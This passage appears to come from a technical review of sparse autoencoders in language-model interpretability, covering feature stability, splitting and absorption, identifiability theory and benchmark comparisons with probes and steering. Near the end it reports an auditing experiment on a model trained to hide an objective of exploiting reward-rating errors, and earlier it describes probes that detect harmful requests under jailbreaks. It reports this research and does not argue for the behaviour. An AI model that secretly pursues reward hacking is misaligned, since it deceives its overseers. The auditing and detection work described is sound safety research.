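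Activations are much less tidy on ordinary text than on the prompts. Gupta and colleagues collected nearly 50,000 web excerpts ending in the name of a day, and the spread of activations for each day was almost as large as the distance between neighbouring days. The seven clusters became clear only after they substituted each of the seven days into every excerpt and subtracted the average.

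## Controls: how much the features depend on the data, the seed and the dictionary

The ring of weekdays might reflect correlations between words in the training text, and so might learned features. These features may also depend on the random seed used in SAE training and on the number of units in the dictionary. Researchers test for such effects by changing the data, the seed or the dictionary size and training again.

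### Random language models

Text has its own structure, and some of it passes into a model's activations. To check what an SAE would find in a network that had learned nothing, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer transformer. This preserves the distribution of the weights but destroys the structure learned in training. Many units of the resulting SAE fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or the full stop. Others fired on parts of recognisable contexts like LaTeX or code, but the researchers could not sensibly describe which parts. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens does.

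In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar control on larger models and got a less reassuring result. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the residual stream and had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 units from each SAE. In the fuzzing test, units from the random 6.9-billion-parameter model scored about as well as units from the trained one. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared.

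The two results conflict less than they seem to. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. Units in later layers of the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens, while units in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, much like the single-token units Bricken and colleagues had found. A unit that fires only on "span" is very easy to explain, so it gets a high score even though it reflects almost no computation. Model size also affected the comparison, with small random models scoring relatively low and the gap narrowing as the models grew.

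A short calculation shows why a random network can preserve this structure. Suppose an activation is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists their strengths. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same and just as sparse, so an SAE can still find them. In toy experiments, random MLPs seemed to make their inputs even sparser. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more in their random transformers.

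Some tests distinguish trained models from random ones better than explanation scores do. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for SAEs, compares SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on a randomly initialised version of the same model. Explanations scored only slightly higher for the trained model. The gap was large for sparse probing, which checks whether a few units can predict a labelled concept such as the sentiment of a text. It was also large for a test of removing a spurious correlation from a classifier.

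*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) tests an SAE made of 131,072 random directions. Intervening on these directions had uninterpretable effects on the output, even in late layers, where effects are generally easier to interpret. This supports using output effects as an independent check to tell learned features from random directions.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

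Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE. One version kept its decoder directions at their random starting values while the encoder trained as usual, and another kept its encoder vectors random. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction move as long as its cosine with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. The soft-frozen SAEs came close to ordinary ones:

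| Test | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing with one unit | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others intact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This result is less damning than it looks, because a limit of 0.8 still allows a lot of learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to the start. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the main model in these tests, has 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions in it typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen unit can therefore align with a feature far more closely than a random direction would.

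When the random directions were kept completely fixed during training, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Probing scores hardly fell. At one sparsity setting, this SAE and the ordinary one both scored 0.70, where guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of units, some will match a broad concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

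Another test, on artificial activations, showed that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well with directions that are mostly wrong. The activations were built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and each SAE was given the correct size and sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. The other designs recovered almost none but still explained about two thirds of the variance.

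### Retraining the model, or only the autoencoder

Bricken and colleagues checked whether their features reappeared in their second one-layer transformer, which had a different random seed and its own SAE. They matched each feature in the first dictionary to the feature in the second whose activations correlated best with its own across the same texts. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons in the same way. Each feature had eight times as many possible matches as each neuron, which probably explains a little of the gap.

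This makes it unlikely that most of the features are accidents of one run. But both transformers were trained on the same text, so a regularity in that text could have produced similar features in both. The researchers had also seen single neurons for base64, hexadecimal numbers and words in capitals in earlier models with a different activation function. An SAE can't have created those neurons.

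Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same language model and the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. They matched the units of two SAEs one-to-one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder directions. A unit counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. For SAEs with 32,768 units on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, 42 per cent of the units were shared, compared with 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,072 units on Llama 3 8B.

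The two studies matched features differently, so these percentages don't show that retraining an SAE changes the features more than retraining the whole model does. Bricken and colleagues compared activations and let several features share the same best match. Paulo and Belrose required each feature to have a unique match, with close agreement between two sets of vectors. Two features can fire on mostly the same tokens without meeting that standard.

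Even so, with nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the units in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. These units were harder to explain on average, but some had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in another SAE was only about 0.10. Someone who trained only the other SAE would probably have missed this feature.

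The overlap fell when the SAE had more units or more of them active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90 per cent of units shared. A shared seed can also create agreement. Other researchers had matched features between adjacent layers using SAEs from Gemma Scope, whose makers told Paulo and Belrose that they had started every SAE from the same seed.

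Ordinary quality measures don't show whether features are reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of data and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction and probing were already close to the reference, but only 2 per cent of the units matched it under a strict one-to-one test. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. The paper also cites Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the units that change between seeds contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces, which do recur. Two runs may therefore find the same subspace but divide it differently, as they would when tiling a curve.

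### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of the dictionary changes the features even when the model and the text stay the same. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature with 512 units, three with 4,096 and many more with 16,384. The three reflect real differences in the text. One fires mainly on letters and another on digits. The digit feature gives less support to a digit as the next token, because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. The third fires on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, which the researchers recognized after noticing its strong response to "ICAgICAg", the base64 encoding of six spaces.

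Bricken and colleagues conjecture that features split because the model has an idealised set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and a small dictionary covers each cluster with a less specific unit. If so, the small dictionary summarises the larger ones, and choosing the right number of units matters less. This would also explain why small dictionaries for the trained model contain many single-token units. For example, one unit fires on the letter P at the start of a word, and larger dictionaries replace it with many units for P in different contexts. However, the splits don't form a neat tree, because features also merge as the dictionary grows.

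Absorption fits this picture less well. *A is for Absorption* (2024) examines it using the first letters of words, where the right answer is known. The researchers trained classifiers to detect a first letter from the activations of only a few units in the Gemma Scope SAEs. Accuracy for L jumped when they allowed two units instead of one, so detection of L was split between two units, while a second unit made little difference for N.

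In Dorrell's example of absorption, a unit for words starting with S fails to fire on "short" because a narrower unit fires on that word instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this for the same reason it favours one unit for "red triangle" over separate units for "red" and "triangle". A researcher who checks only the texts that activate the S unit will find that the label fits and will miss words like "short". Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, so a larger dictionary doesn't simply add detail to a smaller one.

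Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any dictionary gives a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. When they inserted units from a larger SAE into a smaller one, some could replace similar units, but others improved the smaller SAE's performance, so its dictionary must have been incomplete. They then trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a large SAE and found that many of the large SAE's units were combinations of units like those in a smaller one, and so could be divided further. They still consider SAEs useful and suggest choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

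### When activations determine the dictionary

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives conditions under which only one sparse dictionary fits. First, every activation vector must be an exact sum of at most K of the model's M feature directions. Second, different choices of at most K features and their strengths must give clearly different vectors. The pentagon from the toy models fails this condition when two features can be active at once, because features 1 and 3 together can produce the same vector as feature 2 alone. Third, every combination of K features must occur somewhere in the data, with strengths that vary freely.

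Under these conditions, no other exact dictionary can represent every input with fewer than K active directions, and one with fewer than M directions in total must use at least 2K on some inputs. A dictionary with the same M and K must be the true one, apart from the order of its directions.

Features that always occur together break the last condition. Suppose that features with directions d₁ and d₂ are always active at the same strength a. Together they contribute

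a d₁ + a d₂ = a (d₁ + d₂)

Only the sum d₁ + d₂ appears in the activations. A single unit pointing along this sum fits them perfectly, and so does any other pair of directions with the same sum, so more data of the same kind can't separate the two features. Researchers would need texts in which only one feature occurs, or later weights that act differently on the two directions.

For a parent feature p, such as "dog", and a child feature c, such as "labrador", the ambiguity is smaller. The child is active only when the parent is, and for any λ of at least 0

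zₚ dₚ + z_c d_c = (zₚ + λz_c) dₚ + z_c (d_c − λdₚ)

Both sides have a parent unit and a child unit that fire on the same texts, but the child's direction differs. The activations can therefore determine when the labrador unit fires without determining its direction, which matters to anyone who wants to steer with it.

### What the training objective rules out

Dorrell's analysis, from June 2026, shows that the usual objective, reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, never favours such a pair of units. Take two units whose directions have cosine c. If the dictionary is optimal, then −c must lie within the range of

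z₂ / (average of z₂) − 1

over the tokens on which unit 1 is off. Let unit 1 detect dogs and unit 2 labradors. When unit 1 is off, there is no labrador either, so z₂ is 0 and the expression is always −1. The condition then requires c to be 1, which would make the two directions identical. So an optimal dictionary can't contain both units, even if the model has separate directions for both properties.

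Splitting removes the problem by giving each breed its own unit. If each unit is active at strength 1 on 1 per cent of tokens, the poodle unit may be on or off when the labrador unit is off, so the expression ranges from −1 to 99 and any cosine is allowed. Absorption has the same effect, because it turns the dog unit into a unit for dogs other than labradors, which never fires together with the labrador unit.

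Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of units on text like its training data, but did find violations on French, German and code. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary, and the theory doesn't account for the limits of a real encoder. Still, it means a dictionary with no parent-and-child pairs is no evidence that the model lacks hierarchies.

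With enough units, an optimal dictionary can give every data point its own direction. This is a problem for the idealised features of Bricken and colleagues, which they describe as what an SAE would find with an unlimited dictionary.

### A test for atomic features

Peng and colleagues, writing in October 2026, are more optimistic. They prove that even a dictionary with too few units recovers the most common of the true features, which they call atomic, if its sparsity is right. The guarantee is weak. If the nth most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/n², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of the dictionary size. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the proof guarantees.

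The theory makes predictions that researchers can check without knowing the true features. Peng and colleagues tested them on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAE dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units. One prediction is that common features should persist as the dictionary grows. In SAEs with 4,096 units, 69 to 73 per cent of the directions had a close match in every larger SAE. Another is that features should recur when the training data change. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent of directions matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components.

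The most surprising prediction is that a parent feature lost to splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. In one case, Peng and colleagues followed a unit for words starting with "a". The table gives the share of words with each prefix on which it fired:

| Units in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
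| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 units, separate units for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the broad unit on most of those words. At 131,072, the dictionary contained both the broad unit and the narrow ones. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active units as the largest, so excessive sparsity may cause more of the splitting than dictionary size does. This may also reconcile the result with Dorrell's. An L1 penalty penalizes every additional activation, but a TopK SAE with enough active units can use both the broad unit and a narrow one without an added penalty.

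The results are also compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose. The 4,096-unit dictionaries have about 3,000 persistent directions, which is only about 2 per cent of the size of the largest dictionary. There could be a stable core of common features and a long tail that changes from run to run. Across the two embedding models, from different companies, about 11,000 features in the largest dictionaries had activations correlated at 0.7 or more. This is stronger evidence of universality than retraining one architecture provides, but these features still make up only about 8 per cent of each dictionary. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their predictions on the residual stream of a language model.

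### Stable features and features in use

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* gives conditions under which SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same units. The SAEs must have the same objective and representative samples of the same data, training must approach the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the units. These conditions don't concern what the language model does with the units.

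Perfect agreement between runs would therefore rule out the seed as the source of a feature, but not the data or the objective. An SAE trained repeatedly on a random network could find the same single-token units every time, because each token keeps its own direction in that network. Absorption could also recur in every run, because it lowers the loss. Similarly, the number of subcomponents that VPD finds stays steady as its capacity grows, but that number could still depend on the data or the objective.

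Instability undermines any argument that a model lacks a feature because one SAE did not find it. It matters much less for the claim that a particular direction affects the output, since researchers can test that by intervening on the direction, whether or not another SAE would have found it.

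## Comparisons with simpler methods on tasks with known answers

A label for a learned feature is easy to defend because a researcher can widen it to fit a counterexample or call the counterexample noise. A task with a known answer leaves less room for this. For example, researchers know whether a name belongs to a basketball player before they train an SAE, and they can test a simpler method on the same names. If the simpler method does as well, the SAE's success on the task is no evidence that it was needed.

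### Directions from a few examples

Templeton and colleagues compared features with a simpler method in a few case studies on Claude 3 Sonnet. They took the positive and negative examples they had used to find a feature and subtracted the activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones to get a direction. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them most. Steering with the directions also mostly failed, even where steering with the feature had worked.

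They warned that the result covers only the "few-shot" setting, and some arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the activations, and everything else about a text, such as its topic and punctuation, adds an unrelated vector of length 5. With n examples of each kind, the cosine between the computed direction and the true one is about

1 / √(1 + 2 · 5² / n)

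This is 0.14 with one example of each kind and 0.77 with 72. An SAE has already been trained on a huge amount of text, so one or two prompts are often enough to pick out a useful feature. This helps someone with two examples, but it is little evidence of what happens with a hundred.

### Probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page, and recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text. They trained ordinary probes directly on those activations, and trained SAE probes on only the 16 or 128 learned features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They expected the SAE probes to help when data were scarce or unreliable, because a classifier restricted to meaningful features should be less likely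 to fit irrelevant patterns.

In their main test, they simulated someone who can try every available method. For each task, they picked the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with five ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly, so the probe was usually a bad choice on those tasks. Adding SAE probes also did not meaningfully improve the scores with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5 per cent of the data. When they flipped up to half the labels at random, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression.

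Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset. They used each feature's maximum over the whole text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the maximum on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. They then let the ordinary probes combine tokens too, by learning how much weight to give each one, and the share fell to 8.7 per cent. Their follow-up post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes a pattern in which early results looked promising for SAEs until the researchers found a strong baseline.

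The SAE probes also generalized poorly to new kinds of text. A single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99 (guessing would score 0.5). When the researchers translated the phrase into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature doesn't fire on the French words. Its automatically generated label, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad. Removing features that looked irrelevant raised the AUC by only 0.02 to 0.05 on the two tasks where it helped, so irrelevant features were not the main problem.

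In one case, an SAE feature did clearly better than an ordinary probe. The feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Many of the sentences where it disagreed with the official label really were ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models judged 25 per cent of the labels wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature beat the probe by a wide margin, probably because the probe had learned from the wrong labels and the feature had not. But the researchers could also find the mislabelled sentences by checking where the probe disagreed with the labels, so they didn't need an SAE to discover them.

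### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in March 2025 on a task closer to safety work, detecting when a user asks Gemma 2 9B for something harmful, whether or not the model complies. The test set came from different sources than the 4,046 training examples and used different jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. It also contained harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous prompt.

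An ordinary linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 even on this test set. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks, although the team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The problem is partly that the SAE discards relevant information. An ordinary probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored only about 0.002 lower than one trained on the real activations for familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower for new kinds. This loss would barely have shown up on an ordinary test set, which contains only familiar kinds of prompt.

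Another possible reason, which would apply even to a perfect SAE, is that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features. Suppose it is the sum of 100 independent features that vary equally. A dense probe can capture the whole sum as one direction, but a probe limited to 20 of the features captures 20 per cent of the variance, so its correlation with the target is only 0.45. Smith and colleagues guess that there are several causes, including features that the SAEs missed or learned badly.

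The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because inspecting their features helped the team fix a problem in the data that would also have affected the ordinary probe. The team noticed that one of the best features at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the ordinary probe would presumably have relied on them.

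The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research, partly because other groups had found negative results on probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), and partly because the clear successes were in rather niche settings. It no longer expected SAEs to be a "game-changer" and suspected that the field had invested too much in them, though it did not call them useless.

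### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both detecting concepts and steering with them. The concepts, 500 for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, came from the automatic labels of SAE features. A language model wrote texts containing each concept, and 144 labelled examples were available for training.

For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score is their harmonic mean, so a response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat the concept and ignore the question.

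| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
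| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns one direction for both detecting concepts and steering. Difference in means had failed for Templeton and colleagues with a few examples. With 72 examples of each kind, difference in means detected concepts best and steered better than SAE features did.

The two SAE rows show that much of the problem lies in the labels. Each concept was the label of a particular feature, but that feature detected it poorly. When the researchers instead used the labelled examples to choose a feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the best feature for a concept was often not the one with that label. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract patterns.

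Better detection did not improve steering. The linear probe is an even clearer example, with nearly the best detection score and nearly the worst steering score. Success at detection is poor evidence that a direction will control the model, because a direction can separate texts very well without being one that the model uses to produce such text.

### Choosing features for their effects

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They predicted that a post had the tag when the share of its tokens on which the feature fired passed a threshold. A good match fired on most posts with the tag and few without it. They then kept the 50 best matches among the features that passed a test of their effect on the output.

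Steering with features chosen this way, and with the strength tuned separately for each feature, came close to LoRA in AxBench but still fell short of prompting. This shows that an SAE contains some features that steer well, but not that it has a good feature for every concept someone might ask for, because this selection method keeps only the concepts that the SAE matches well. The method also needs labelled data, which reduces the appeal of SAEs as a way to learn features without labels. Jørgensen and Hansen found usable features in both sparser and less sparse SAEs, so sparsity is probably not the main reason the SAEs in AxBench scored low.

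### Do better training scores help?

Better SAEs might also close the gap, but researchers need a way to judge which SAEs are better. Most new designs have aimed for lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity. *SAEBench* tests whether that helps by evaluating more than 200 SAEs, covering seven designs, on eight measures.

One of these measures starts with a classifier that should predict a person's profession but has also learned to rely on gender. The researchers set the features most related to gender, typically 20, to zero and check whether the classifier gets better at predicting profession. This works only if a small group of features captures nearly everything about gender and little about profession. Steering is an easier test, since adjusting one strong feature can change behaviour even when the concept is spread over many others.

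Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries, reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and automated interpretability scores for every design, but they made most designs worse at isolating concepts. Matryoshka SAEs generally got better at it. Choosing an SAE for its low reconstruction error, or enlarging it to reduce that error, could therefore result in one that separates concepts less cleanly.

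Matryoshka SAEs outperformed other SAEs on the gender test in Gemma 2 2B but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M, which may not represent concepts such as professions well enough for the test to work. Methods other than SAEs still do better on several of the benchmark's tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues tried eight SAE designs on their probing tasks and found that newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

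### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. In probing, steering and unlearning, someone has already named the concept. SAE features are computed from the activations, so they can't contain more information about a known concept than the activations do. But an SAE can provide a list of candidate concepts, which a probe can't do because it needs a concept to start from.

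Their best evidence comes from earlier work by Movva and colleagues on questions such as what makes people click on a headline. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, picked the features that best predicted clicks and had a language model describe them. Each description is a hypothesis that researchers can check by labelling headlines directly. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting short phrases, and human raters found them more helpful.

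Unreliable features are less of a problem for generating hypotheses than for detection. Suppose a feature for surprise fires on only half of all surprising headlines. It would miss half the cases as a detector, but it could still lead researchers to consider surprise, which they can then test on the headlines without the feature.

However, this success is mostly about the text of the headlines, which would have the same properties if no language model existed. Smith and colleagues similarly say they learned more from their question-mark feature about their dataset than about Gemma. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Peng and colleagues count as the other main success, do concern the model. But researchers could check those graphs only against their own interventions, because they had no independent record of how Haiku adds or plans a rhyme.

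An experiment in 2025 came closer to a test of discovery with a known answer. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the automated ratings used to train it. Four teams who didn't know about the objective looked for anything wrong with the model. Three found it, using SAEs, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not. SAEs therefore helped the teams find something they hadn't been told to look for. But searching the training data by meaning was also a good baseline, so the result doesn't show that the teams needed SAEs.

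Ordinary probes can also find flaws in datasets that SAEs reveal. One SAE feature separated human text from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, although it fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. This led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They later found the same pattern by running an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it was most active. SAEs still have practical advantages, because they can separate clues that one probe would blend together, and public SAEs often come with labels.

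### What the laboratories use

The main laboratories now use SAEs and related tools alongside other methods. In its 2025 report, Google DeepMind's team expected linear probes to be useful for monitoring frontier models with little compute. It planned to work on comparing versions of a model and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. It kept SAEs for exploring puzzling behaviour, and several of the same researchers released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

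OpenAI's study of persona features used an SAE to search for an unknown cause by comparing GPT-4o before and after harmful training. Anthropic has moved towards transcoders and attribution graphs, and its study of line breaks combined features with geometry. These uses fit Peng and colleagues' argument fairly well, since the researchers mostly wanted to find out what had changed or how a computation worked.

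### Weight-based and geometric methods

AxBench also tests simple geometric methods. Difference in means, which uses only the average positions of two groups of activations, is one of the strongest methods. Principal component analysis did badly at both tasks, but the direction of greatest variation that it finds may be unrelated to the concept. These results provide little evidence about circles and other curves, because the benchmark uses a single direction for each method and a curve needs at least two.

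None of the large comparisons above includes a method that splits weight matrices, so the absence of bad results for these methods is not evidence in their favour. The closest equivalents are the hand-made emoticon edit, which Bushnaq and colleagues compared with LoRA on one example they had picked, and comparisons between weight components and transcoders. The transcoder comparisons show which of two interpretability methods does better, but not whether either beats a simple probe or a prompt.

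### Usefulness and truth

These tests measure how useful a method is, which can differ from how well it describes the model. In AxBench, a classifier that only counts words, without using the model, detects concepts almost as well as the best-chosen SAE feature. Prompting is the best method for steering, but it doesn't explain the model's internals.

An SAE can also describe the model correctly and still do worse than a simpler method. The "living room" feature failed in French, but Gemma may well have a separate feature for the English phrase, in which case the SAE was right and only the label was wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

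The negative results do count against more specific claims. If a feature is labeled with a concept but detects that concept badly, the label poorly describes when the feature fires. If a linear probe easily detects harmful intent but no single SAE feature does, a list of SAE features is an unreliable guide to what information a model has.

Researchers can test whether an SAE finds the true features only if they know what those features are, as Korznikov and colleagues did for their artificial activations. For trained networks, Kantamneni and colleagues suggest repeating the probe comparison on models that play board games, because the rules and the board state give researchers a good idea of what those models should represent.
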